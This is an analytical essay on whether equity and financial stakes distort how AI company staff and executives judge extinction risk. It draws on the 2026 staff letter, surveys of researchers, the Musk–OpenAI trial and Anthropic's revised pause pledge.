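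Deciding whom to include is harder. Executives usually make the final decision, and they own far more shares than the evaluators. The arrangement could also make the job less attractive, because evaluators might receive cash equal to the value of their colleagues' equity when it was granted, and that equity might then grow to many times that value. Carlsmith raised a similar concern that if companies pay safety staff less than others, strong researchers who care about both safety and money might choose different work.

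The main objection to paying evaluators in cash is that equity can make their warnings more credible. When an evaluator raises an alarm that could wipe out her savings, her colleagues have good reason to think she means it. Her warning is a costly signal, an act too expensive for someone who did not hold the belief. The invented example below shows what a company might gain and lose by using equity to make warnings more credible. The company has 100 models to assess, of which 20 are dangerous, and evaluators with equity are slower to raise the alarm.

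| | Evaluators with equity | Evaluators paid in cash |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about the 20 dangerous models | 10 | 16 |
| Warnings about the 80 safe models | 2 | 8 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 83% | 67% |
| Dangerous models released if managers heed every warning | 10 | 4 |
| Dangerous models released if managers heed only evaluators who are right at least 80% of the time | 10 | 20 |

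Paying evaluators in cash is better if managers listen, because the evaluators miss fewer dangers, but equity is better if managers ignore all but the most credible warnings. The disagreement depends largely on whether the greater problem is evaluators failing to raise the alarm or companies failing to act on it.

Supporters of cash reply that a company's safety procedures are already broken if its response depends on how much the evaluator stands to lose. The commenter who raised the costly-signal objection agreed, but did not expect companies to have good procedures. He also suggested that colleagues might trust an evaluator more if they saw her as one of their own. He still concluded that companies should pay evaluators in cash, because he did not trust every evaluator to resist the conflict of interest.

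The best arrangement may also depend on who needs convincing. Outsiders often suspect that AI companies talk about extinction because it is good for business, so they may not realise that a warning could cost an employee money. They would probably find someone with no shares more convincing. Colleagues know what a warning would do to the share price, and may listen to someone who would lose money alongside them. An employee can also give up equity by resigning, but can then no longer evaluate the company's next model. Jacob Coxon did this when he left Anthropic over safety concerns two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to another Axios *Scoop* (2026).

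A reader asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable accepting equity. His job might require him to say that further training or deployment was unsafe, and the reader thought he should not stand to lose huge sums by saying so. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and that refusing the equity would do a lot to remove it. But he said the amount was too large to turn down casually. He could donate some of it, and he also cared about his own security and freedom, helping his family and perhaps having children.

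He decided to accept the equity for now, assuming he stayed long enough for it to vest, and to consider giving it up later. Waiting would make that decision harder, because he would have more money at stake and would have spent years among colleagues who had kept their equity. He had said in his original post that he would try to arrange his life so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value. That would reduce the pressure on him, but he recognised that some would remain.

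### Staff would die too

A catastrophe could kill AI company staff and their families too, and their equity would be no use to them if they died. Many people conclude that staff would not keep doing this work unless they had carefully examined the risk and found it acceptable.

But most employees are like the miner who could not install the protection himself, because their beliefs have very little effect on whether they survive. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an engineer values her survival and her family's at $50 million, and that speaking up would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by one in a million. Speaking up is then worth $50 to her, far less than the expected cost of $100,000 in the earlier example of an employee with $5 million in unvested shares. So even if she cares a great deal about staying alive, she has almost no selfish reason to find out whether the danger is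 real.

The objection is stronger for a chief executive, whose decisions might change the risk by whole percentage points. But if he believes a rival would create the same danger six months later, he will think stopping would save hardly anyone. The argument that someone worse would build the AI therefore removes much of his selfish reason to examine the danger, and so much of his reason to check the argument itself.

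Even people who can protect themselves from a danger don't always recognize it. Most of Enron's employees could have saved their pensions by selling the company's stock, but didn't. A distant danger is also easier to explain away than an immediate one. People would soon stop selling a medicine that killed all its users within a week, but they might find reasons to keep selling a profitable one that killed its users ten years later.

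Continuing to work at an AI company doesn't prove that someone considers the risk acceptable. Carlsmith joined Anthropic while believing that the company had a serious chance of playing an important role in human extinction.

Staff would have more reason to learn the truth if they could act together. If 2,000 engineers spoke up at once and their effects added up, the benefit to each would rise from $50 to $100,000, which would match the expected cost. That cost would probably fall, since no company could easily fire them all.

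## What do AI company staff say they believe about the danger?

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a public letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning development in which AI systems do most of the research that produces better AI. The signatories publicly affirmed a danger that threatens their income, whereas on the simplest reading of Sinclair's sentence, people deny any such danger.

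### Who signed the July letter

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list that day. It has 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total passed 1,200 within a day, according to Fortune (2026).

Andrew Trask used LinkedIn headcounts to estimate that 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind had signed by that evening, according to figures quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026). The DeepMind figure is probably too high, because Trask seems to have counted signers from all of Google but divided by DeepMind's headcount alone. Anthropic's staff have far more of their wealth tied to frontier AI than Google's do, yet they signed at about five times the rate. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a financial stake simply made people play down the danger, though the companies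 differ in many other ways, starting with whom they hire.

The number of signatures doesn't show how many people think extinction is likely, because the letter was mild. Shivam points out in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* that the signers wanted governments to be able to slow development later if they had to, but did not call for a pause or propose slowing today's models. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed although he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Nate Kratzer of Meta signed although he thought good outcomes were the most likely. Luke Bennett of Anthropic, by contrast, warned of "a very dark future ahead of us if we don't get this right."

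Signing also carried little risk. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Dario Amodei signed it himself. The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not sign. But he said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An employee who publicly agrees with her employer risks little, so her signature is only weak evidence of what she believes. Even so, 267 signers, almost a quarter, withheld their names. Some may have feared trouble at work, and others may have wanted to avoid attention.

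The request also suited shareholders better than a pause by their company alone would have. Many signers' comments argue for acting jointly. "We can't do this unless everyone does," wrote Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no one was willing to stop unilaterally. Swante Scholz of Google was unusually direct about his own employer, saying he worried that it was adding to a race that made catastrophe much more likely.

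### What named employees have said

Six weeks later Jacob Coxon, who had also signed the letter, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed this. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. He was talking about future systems; he described the risk from present models as low, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

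In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that a figure like Hubinger's sounds scientific but has no data behind it. She is right that nobody can calculate it from past cases, which makes it poor evidence of the true risk, but it is much better evidence of what Hubinger believes, the subject of this section.

Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Senior staff usually hold more equity, so if Marks is right, the people with the most money at stake are also the most worried. He gave no figures, and at Anthropic the pattern could result from who joined first. Most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan,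 2026). They were already worried when they joined, and joining early is part of why they are now rich. They evidently still worry despite their wealth, but they might worry more without it.

Employees of other companies have given similar or higher figures. Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the risk at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. These figures can't be averaged because Williams's is conditional and Hubinger's covers a different period.

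Nanda gave his estimate in a series of interviews filmed by the nonprofit Palisade Research. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes the first twelve interviews, which were with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that safety teams are over-represented. When the conversation turned to marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

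### What they say in private

Public warnings could be marketing, so it helps to know what staff say privately. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that after Coxon resigned, an Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying," and added, "It's just public-facing now." The article also includes accounts from a dozen employees of several companies, six of whom said that some staff were urging top executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards.

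The messages suggest that staff had been expressing a worry in private that many of them had not expressed in public. If the public alarm were only marketing, private conversations should be calmer than public statements. The pattern fits staff keeping quiet better than it fits them deliberately exaggerating or downplaying their worry. But employees who share such messages with a reporter probably want the worry to get out, and people who found Coxon's post ridiculous may have been chatting somewhere else.

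The journalist Jasmine Sun interviewed researchers at frontier AI companies off the record, for about an hour each. In June 2026 she told Zershaaneh Qureshi, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that she had found a "quiet consensus" among researchers of differing politics that AI would displace huge numbers of workers within a few years. When she asked what they would tell an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school, almost all had no idea and said there would not be many jobs left.

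Sun did not say how many people she interviewed, and some were her friends. Still, researchers gain nothing commercially by telling her this off the record, and the belief is uncomfortable for people building the technology.

She heard several reasons for carrying on. Some researchers were optimistic about what AI would do for humanity, and others thought it would arrive whatever they did. Some wanted to secure their own future before most people fell into a "permanent underclass". For this last group, believing in the danger makes the money more attractive, because people who expect AI to destroy most jobs have an unusually good reason to want shares in a company building it. Owning those shares also gives them no reason to change their minds about the danger.

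Sun also met influential people in the wider AI world who were indifferent to whether humans stayed in control, or preferred that machines take over. She doesn't think these views are common inside the companies. People who hold them would not see a high chance of AI displacing humanity as a reason to stop building it.

### Whether the worried staff are typical

Everyone quoted so far chose to speak, and their colleagues may think differently. Leo Gao guessed on LessWrong that few of his colleagues at OpenAI take the risk of extinction seriously. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, thought that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but that OpenAI's had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes." Neither had survey data.

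The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that emails people who have published at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts says it reached 18,459 working addresses in October 2023 and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Some respondents estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which presents the results, gives a median of 5% both for researchers in industry and for those in universities.

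Respondents also divided probability among the possible long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table shows the median probability for each effect, from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The columns do not add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median.

| Long-run effect on humanity | Industry | Universities |
|---|---|---|
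| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as extinction | 5% | 5% |

Researchers in industry were slightly more hopeful about the benefits and no less worried about the harms. The gaps are small, and people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so equal medians can hide real differences. The median could be 5% in both groups even if a fifth of one group and two-fifths of the other had answered 50%. "Industry" is also a broad category that gives a researcher at a bank or a car manufacturer the same weight as one at OpenAI.

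AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, 10% of recipients replied, and 1,580 responses were analyzed. The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment had risen to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. The researchers think that staff at frontier AI companies are probably under-represented, because the addresses came from conferences where those companies publish less and less. People whose employers keep their work secret for commercial reasons therefore don't get invitations.

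With so few replies, the respondents may also be unusually worried. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* raised this concern about the 2023 results. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, asked how large the bias might be, and whether the commenter meant that worried researchers were about three times as likely as others to reply. About 40% of respondents had put the risk at 10% or more. If people with that view were three times as likely to reply, they would make up only about 18% of those invited. This bias would distort the comparison between industry and universities only if it affected one group more than the other. It might, since a worried employee could be warier of answering than a worried professor.

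Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how the extinction question is framed. In reply, AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that the researchers randomly assigned different versions of the question, and that the median answer to each version was 5% or 10% in 2023. Even a leading question should push people in industry and universities in much the same direction.

Concern about AI risk also varies with how much people know about the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of AI experts, found the least concern about catastrophe among those least familiar with AI safety research. The paper treats knowledge as an influence on people's estimates, although worried people may also read more about safety. AI Impacts found a similar pattern in 2023, when respondents who had thought a lot about extinction gave a median estimate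 of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little about it. Frontier company staff have probably thought about it more than most researchers. They could therefore be more worried than the average researcher and still be less worried than they would be without their shares.

There is even less survey data on regulation. Almost 40% of the 103 AI researchers Cybernews polled in October 2026 wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. A sample of 103 is too small to compare views across employers. None of these surveys samples frontier company staff well, so nobody can say how worried the typical employee is.

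### Believing in the danger and building anyway

The statements do show that a large stake doesn't always make people deny the danger. Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Chris Olah all signed the July letter, and each held about $20 billion of Anthropic shares when the company listed. Denial may still be common among the thousands of employees who have said nothing.

A more refined version of Sinclair's idea could still be true. A financial stake may affect someone's judgement that her own company should keep building, without changing her estimate of the danger.

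Suppose an Anthropic researcher thinks there is a 15% chance of catastrophe if her company carries on. As far as safety goes, whether it should carry on depends on the chance of catastrophe if it stopped. If she puts that chance at 16%, she should conclude that carrying on makes the world safer, but at 14% she should conclude the opposite. Her financial stake could reverse her conclusion by shifting this second estimate two points, without changing the 15% she gives in public. To feel equally comfortable by denying the danger, she would have to convince herself that the 15% risk was close to zero, while colleagues like Hubinger were publishing figures above 10%.

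Social pressure at Anthropic probably works in the same direction. The company describes itself as safety-first, so an employee who dismissed the danger would seem out of place, but one who said the world needs Anthropic at the frontier would fit in well.

Many of the reasons staff give for carrying on concern this second estimate. Marks wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Nanda said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risks. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about 50%, but thinks companies exaggerate their need to coordinate and could stop unilaterally. The refined reading would predict Irving's disagreement with those who stay, but he may have thought the same before he left. Those who stay may also be right about their competitors.

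To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to ask one question about the danger and another about the company's effect on it. They would also need to put both questions to outsiders who know as much about AI safety as the staff do.

| | If stakes lower the estimate of danger | If stakes strengthen the case for one's own company | If stakes affect neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | Staff give lower figures than outsiders | Staff and outsiders give similar figures | Staff and outsiders give similar figures |
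| Effect if the employer stopped alone | Staff see little danger to reduce | Staff think it would raise the risk; outsiders are less convinced | Staff and outsiders give similar answers |
| After an employee's stake shrinks | Her estimate of the danger rises | Her estimate stays put, but she grows readier to see the company stop | Neither answer changes |

Selection could produce the same pattern as the middle column, because people tend to join the company they already consider the most responsible. As with the oil workers, it would help to question the same people before and after they join. It would also help to question researchers who move between rivals. If a researcher thought the world needed OpenAI while she worked there, but thought it needed Meta a year after moving to Meta, her opinion of the danger would not explain the change.

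The effect of the stake's size is harder to isolate, but the steep rise in Anthropic's share price before it listed offers a way to do so. Recruits who received options just before a jump in the price could end up much richer than those hired a few weeks later, for reasons that have little to do with their opinions. If both groups arrived with similar views and still agreed about the danger, but the richer group had become more convinced that Anthropic must carry on, the extra money would be the most likely explanation.

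## Did leaders and staff change position as the sums grew?

Nobody has yet compared recruits who joined Anthropic just before and just after a jump in its share price. But in a few cases, people at AI companies said or promised one thing when the sums were small and acted differently once they were larger. OpenAI's change from a charity into a business is the best documented case, because Elon Musk sued over it and his lawyers obtained a founder's private journal.

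### Brockman's journal

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. They wrote in its founding documents that it was "not organized for the private gain of any person", according to The Information. Musk donated about $38 million, left the board in 2018 and later started a rival company, xAI. He sued Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's president, accusing them of betraying the charity to enrich themselves, and the case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026.

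Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the jury entries from Brockman's 2017 journal. That August, according to Local News Matters, Brockman had written, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He agreed on the witness stand that his stake in OpenAI was now worth nearly $30 billion and that he had never invested his own money in the company, the Associated Press reported.

When Brockman wrote that line, the founders were discussing a for-profit company that could raise money for computing power. He and Sutskever proposed giving Musk a bare majority and taking 11% each themselves. With 11%, Brockman would have had his $1 billion once the company was worth about $9 billion. His actual stake, worth $30 billion, is only about 3.5% of OpenAI at its 2026 valuation of $852 billion.

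Brockman said he had been choosing between accepting Musk's terms and letting Musk leave to start his own company. The Miami Herald's *Musk's lawyer pushes OpenAI's Brockman to give back $29 billion* quotes him describing his thinking at the time: "If I can reach a billion dollars, I feel I'm good." Musk's lawyer, Molo, asked several times why, in that case, Brockman had not given the other $29 billion to the nonprofit. The judge said Brockman "hasn't really answered the question." SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman grilled about his $30B personal stake* (2026) reports that Brockman also testified that "compensation was certainly secondary to the mission" and that, when he received his stake in 2018, nothing suggested OpenAI would ever make money.

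The journal deserves more weight than the testimony because Brockman wrote it for himself, years before anyone sued him. It is strong evidence that he was thinking about personal wealth while he weighed OpenAI's structure, but much weaker evidence that wealth decided the matter. People write down all kinds of considerations in a diary, and Musk's lawyers chose which passages the jury would see.

OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (January 2026) includes longer extracts from Brockman's 2017 notes, though without the line about $1 billion. The extracts support OpenAI's main argument, that Musk had also wanted a for-profit. In a call in September 2017, Musk talked about moving from a nonprofit to an "essentially philanthropic endeavor" that would legally be some kind of corporation. OpenAI says the talks failed because Musk insisted on full control. It says he also wanted most of the equity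 and told the others he hoped to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars.

The extracts are less helpful to OpenAI about why the founders wanted a for-profit. The company says it needed one because advanced AI would cost billions of dollars, which donors would never give. That was probably true in the long run. But in November 2017 Brockman estimated that they could need at most $150 million for 2018, and added that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster." He also recorded Altman offering to work out a for-profit if Brockman and Sutskever were "not gonna be happy with the non-profit". They might have been happier with equity, or with keeping OpenAI out of Tesla, the car company that Musk wanted to absorb it.

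Brockman wrote that if he and his colleagues told Musk they were committed to the nonprofit and set up a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie". He thought that converting OpenAI without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". By 2026 he was defending a for-profit built without Musk, and he told the court that its success had created "the most well-capitalized nonprofit in human history".

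This looks like a change of position that suited Brockman's finances. However, Musk was still on the board when Brockman wrote the entry, and Brockman was worried about taking the nonprofit away from him. Musk then left voluntarily and, according to OpenAI, encouraged the others to find their own way of raising billions. Brockman could have held the same principle throughout and decided that it no longer applied, though that would also have been easy to believe for someone who wanted to.

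Brockman had no stake in 2017, so owning $30 billion of equity can't have caused his interest in a for-profit, though the prospect of a fortune might have. The journal is little help in judging whether money changed anyone's view of AI's dangers. On the September call, Sutskever suggested that their mission was to minimise "ex risk", meaning existential risk, by building friendly AI, and Musk agreed. The evidence at the trial was mostly about why the founders changed OpenAI's structure. They could have done that for money and still been just as worried about AI as before.

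On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and it did not rule on the merits of his complaint, according to Fortune (2026). The time limit for suing was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The judge dismissed the claims, and Musk said he would appeal, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. OpenAI's leaders won the case, but no court has decided whether they acted for the mission or for themselves.

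Musk also had a commercial interest, since a victory could have crippled a competitor. One of his expert witnesses, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, testified that the money at stake in the race to build human-level AI could make safety "a secondary consideration". Under cross-examination, he agreed that the same incentives would apply to Musk if Tesla was trying to build it.

### What Sutskever and Altman had at stake

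Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 to found another AI company, testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, up from $5 billion six months earlier, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Despite this financial interest, he confirmed in court that he had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", in a case where Musk wanted $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and its backer Microsoft. Sutskever was under oath and could hardly have said otherwise, but he had first made the accusation voluntarily in 2023.

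The trial also revealed that in 2017 Altman gave Brockman a share, then worth $10 million, in his family office, the firm that manages Altman's personal investments. Musk's wealth manager, Jared Birchall, warned Musk at the time that Brockman would have "a greater allegiance to Sam as a result". Asked in 2026 whether he was loyal to Altman, Brockman replied, "I don't know I would say it quite like that," according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026). Such a gift might influence Brockman differently from equity in OpenAI, by giving him a reason to side with Altman whatever Altman proposed.

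Altman has no direct stake in OpenAI. He has an indirect one through Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm he used to run, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). But a court filing showed that he held more than $2 billion in companies that had dealt with OpenAI, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). These companies include the payments company Stripe, the drug developer Retro Biosciences and Helion, which is trying to build a fusion power plant.

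The Helion case has attracted the most criticism. Altman invested $375 million in the company in 2021. In a letter to him, the House Oversight Committee (2026) cited press reports that he had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in it, at a price that would have raised Helion's valuation more than sixfold. If his stake had risen in proportion, he would have gained far more from that deal than from decades of his OpenAI salary of about $76,000 a year. According to the same reports, some OpenAI employees stayed out of an internal chat channel about the investment because they feared their comments might end up in court.

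Altman now says he should have taken equity. According to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*, he called turning it down a "big trust-destroying thing" and said Brockman had urged him to accept it. His view makes some sense, since people who can't see what a chief executive stands to gain may assume the worst.

Brockman has $30 billion of equity in OpenAI and Altman has none, yet both supported the for-profit, defended it in court and still run it. If direct equity explained most of what OpenAI's leaders did, the two should have behaved quite differently. Equity may have mattered less than critics suppose, or Altman's outside investments, power and fame may have had the same effect on him as equity had on Brockman. We can't determine which from comparing only two people, especially two who have worked together for more than a decade.

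In September 2026 Altman announced that OpenAI would not go public that year. Given everything happening with safety, he said, it would be "an ill-advised moment" (*OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman*, The Indian Express, 2026). If he was putting caution before money, he may have given up very little, because OpenAI's chief financial officer had reportedly told staff a month earlier that the company would probably list in 2027. The next month, asked what would happen if OpenAI's share price dropped, Altman answered "then it falls" (Dina, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*, 2026). He may well mean it, but he owns no shares directly, which makes it easier to say.

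### The staff letter of November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. It had the right to do so because its directors had no duty to make money for shareholders, an arrangement Altman had helped design to protect the company from what Time calls "perverse market incentives". Staff had joined a company that was meant to work this way. When the board first used this power against the chief executive, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. He returned after five days, and two of the three remaining directors who had voted to fire him stepped down.

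Investors had been preparing to buy shares from OpenAI employees at a valuation of more than $80 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale at risk. Time reported that the staff who pressed for his return "held valuable equity in the company". Critics have treated the employees' letter as the moment when they chose their shares over OpenAI's mission.

Signing was in their financial interest. The shares would probably keep their value if the board gave way, but might be worth little, even to those who stayed, if the company lost its leaders and much of its staff. Threatening to leave also carried fairly little risk, because Microsoft had proposed to take Altman, Brockman and other employees into a new subsidiary. Signing the letter was therefore not strong evidence of devotion to Altman.

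But employees had almost every other motive to sign as well. An employee who admired Altman would have signed, and so would one who barely knew him but thought the board was wrecking a company she believed in. The board had said it had lost confidence in Altman but gave the staff no examples of what he had done. Sutskever later confirmed that the remaining directors had discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. An employee who heard about those talks could have distrusted the directors even if she wasn't thinking about her shares.

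Peer pressure must also have played a part, because money can't easily explain the later signatures. The 50th signature might have helped persuade the board, but the 700th could hardly have made a difference, so by then an employee's shares gave her almost no reason to sign. She did have a reason to avoid being one of the few dozen who hadn't signed, particularly if Altman was about to return as her boss.

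Later testimony shows that people could sign the letter without having confidence in Altman. Sutskever had thought about removing him for at least a year, wrote a 52-page document on his conduct and voted to dismiss him before signing. According to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, Sutskever told the court that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, also signed, and has since testified that Altman undermined her and did not always tell the truth.

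Sutskever's reversal is hard to explain by the size of his stake, which was the same when he signed the letter as when he voted against Altman a few days earlier. But OpenAI had become more likely to collapse in those few days. A collapse would have cost him a fortune, but it would also have ended eight years of his work and scattered his colleagues. He hasn't said that he was thinking about money, and there is no way to tell from the testimony how much he was.

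The letter is also poor evidence of what staff believed about AI's dangers. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, testified that the reasons were concerns about his "honesty and candor" and his resistance to board oversight. The board had not told staff that a particular model was unsafe, so staff could side with Altman without dismissing a safety warning.

If researchers had the list of signatures and each person's equity, they could check whether people with little to sell were slower to sign. New recruits would be the most useful group, since they had the same colleagues and the same news but much less money at risk. The answer might still be unclear, because when nine in ten people sign, there is little room for signing rates to differ between people with large and small stakes. The order in which people signed would therefore matter more than who eventually signed.

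### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it must have before it builds or releases more capable models. Anthropic pledged to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. In May 2024 the company's general counsel, Brian Israel, told Time that there was "a very clear economic advantage" in having the best model on the market early, and that this was at least theoretically in tension with more safety testing. He said Anthropic did not want to be "railroaded" into launching a model it wasn't sure was safe.

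Anthropic's rewritten policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic instead committed to publishing plans for improving safety and regular reports on risk.

Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker safeguards would carry on and set the pace. In 2023 it had hoped its example would encourage other companies and governments to adopt similar rules, but they had not done so to the extent it expected.

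Critics thought the company had dropped its promise when it became expensive to keep. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, headed its article *The end of voluntary pauses*. Two years earlier, Toner and Tasha McCauley, another of the directors who dismissed Altman, had predicted in The Economist that self-regulation by AI companies would prove "unenforceable, especially under the pressure of immense profit incentives", as Time reports. Their prediction counts for more than an interpretation made afterwards, but someone who thought that competition would force even an unselfish company to drop its pledge would have predicted the same thing.

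The sums at stake had grown. The tender offer of April 2026, two months after the rewrite, priced shares at about 50 times the average exercise price of the options staff held at the end of 2023. At that price, each founder's shares were worth over $6 billion.

This coincidence is weak evidence that money caused the policy change, because Anthropic's value rose during most of the period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it rose in 11 of the 12 quarters in which the company might have changed its policy. If money had nothing to do with the change, there would still be a 92% chance that the change came in a quarter when the value rose. Suppose that chance would be 100% if money was the cause. By the same arithmetic as for the executive who calls her model safe, someone who thought the two explanations equally likely beforehand should now put the chance that money was the cause at about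 52%.

Progress in AI could also have caused both changes. As models became more useful, customers paid more for them and investors valued the company more highly. Rivals' models also improved, which made Anthropic's argument against stopping alone more plausible. Meanwhile, Anthropic's own models came closer to the abilities the pledge was meant to cover. A promise to pause is easy to keep while the conditions for it are remote, so we would expect any company to reconsider around 2026, even one whose staff were on fixed salaries.

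Weakening the pledge may itself have raised the value of the shares, because a company that is less likely to stop work is usually worth more to investors.

Commercial interest and concern for safety could each explain the new rule. A pause costs Anthropic least when it has a large lead, because customers have nowhere better to go, and most in a close race. A company that cared only about profit would therefore be more willing to promise a pause with a lead than without one. So would a company that cared only about safety, if it believed that pausing without a lead would let less careful rivals overtake it. The same difficulty arises with the Anthropic researcher whose conclusion depended on whether she put the risk without her company at 14% or 16%.

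Part of the criticism applies whatever the motive. People make promises in advance because they expect to be under pressure later and don't fully trust the judgement they will have then. If Anthropic can drop its pledge whenever its leaders sincerely conclude that pausing would be a mistake, the pledge doesn't protect anyone from the errors it was meant to prevent. Anthropic's defenders can reply that it would be foolish to keep a rule based on a mistaken forecast of what rivals would do. They have a point, but other AI companies were already competing hard in 2023, so the danger that rivals would carry on was not new. Anthropic says it has since learned that they would not follow its example.

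Evidence from people without equity in Anthropic, such as the members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, would help separate the explanations. If they had independently reached the same conclusion about the pledge, it would be harder to argue that only people with billions at stake could find the reasoning persuasive. But Anthropic's executives chose the first trustees, which may limit their independence. A record from 2023 of what the founders thought would justify abandoning the pledge would also help, if one exists.

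Anthropic's main reason for carrying on under the revised policy would not apply if the company had a clear lead and could not make its next model safe. A pause would then cost its shareholders a great deal without immediately putting a less careful rival in front. If Anthropic carried on anyway, money would be a much more convincing explanation than fear of competitors.

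## Do AI companies exaggerate danger because it pays?

Many critics suspect that AI companies exaggerate danger because alarm is good for business. This is the opposite of the suspicion discussed so far, that money makes people at these companies play danger down. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X in October 2025 that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". (Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it.) Dario Amodei (2026) acknowledges the accusation in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that Anthropic argues for regulation "even when this gets us accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture".

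A company can profit from a warning without exaggerating it. A locksmith gains business when people worry about burglars, but burglary may still be common. People at an AI company would be exaggerating if they described more danger than they believed there was, or if benefiting from alarm had led them to believe in more danger than the evidence supports.

### How alarm could pay

Warnings about AI's dangers can also advertise its abilities, since an AI capable of taking over the internet could presumably also do useful work for a company, such as its accounts. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei compared future AI to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a description that fits both a threat and a very attractive product. Quartz counted 12 uses of the phrase and wrote that the essay read like a "positioning statement". Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, suspected that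 the calls for caution later that year were meant to win over investors before the AI companies listed, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

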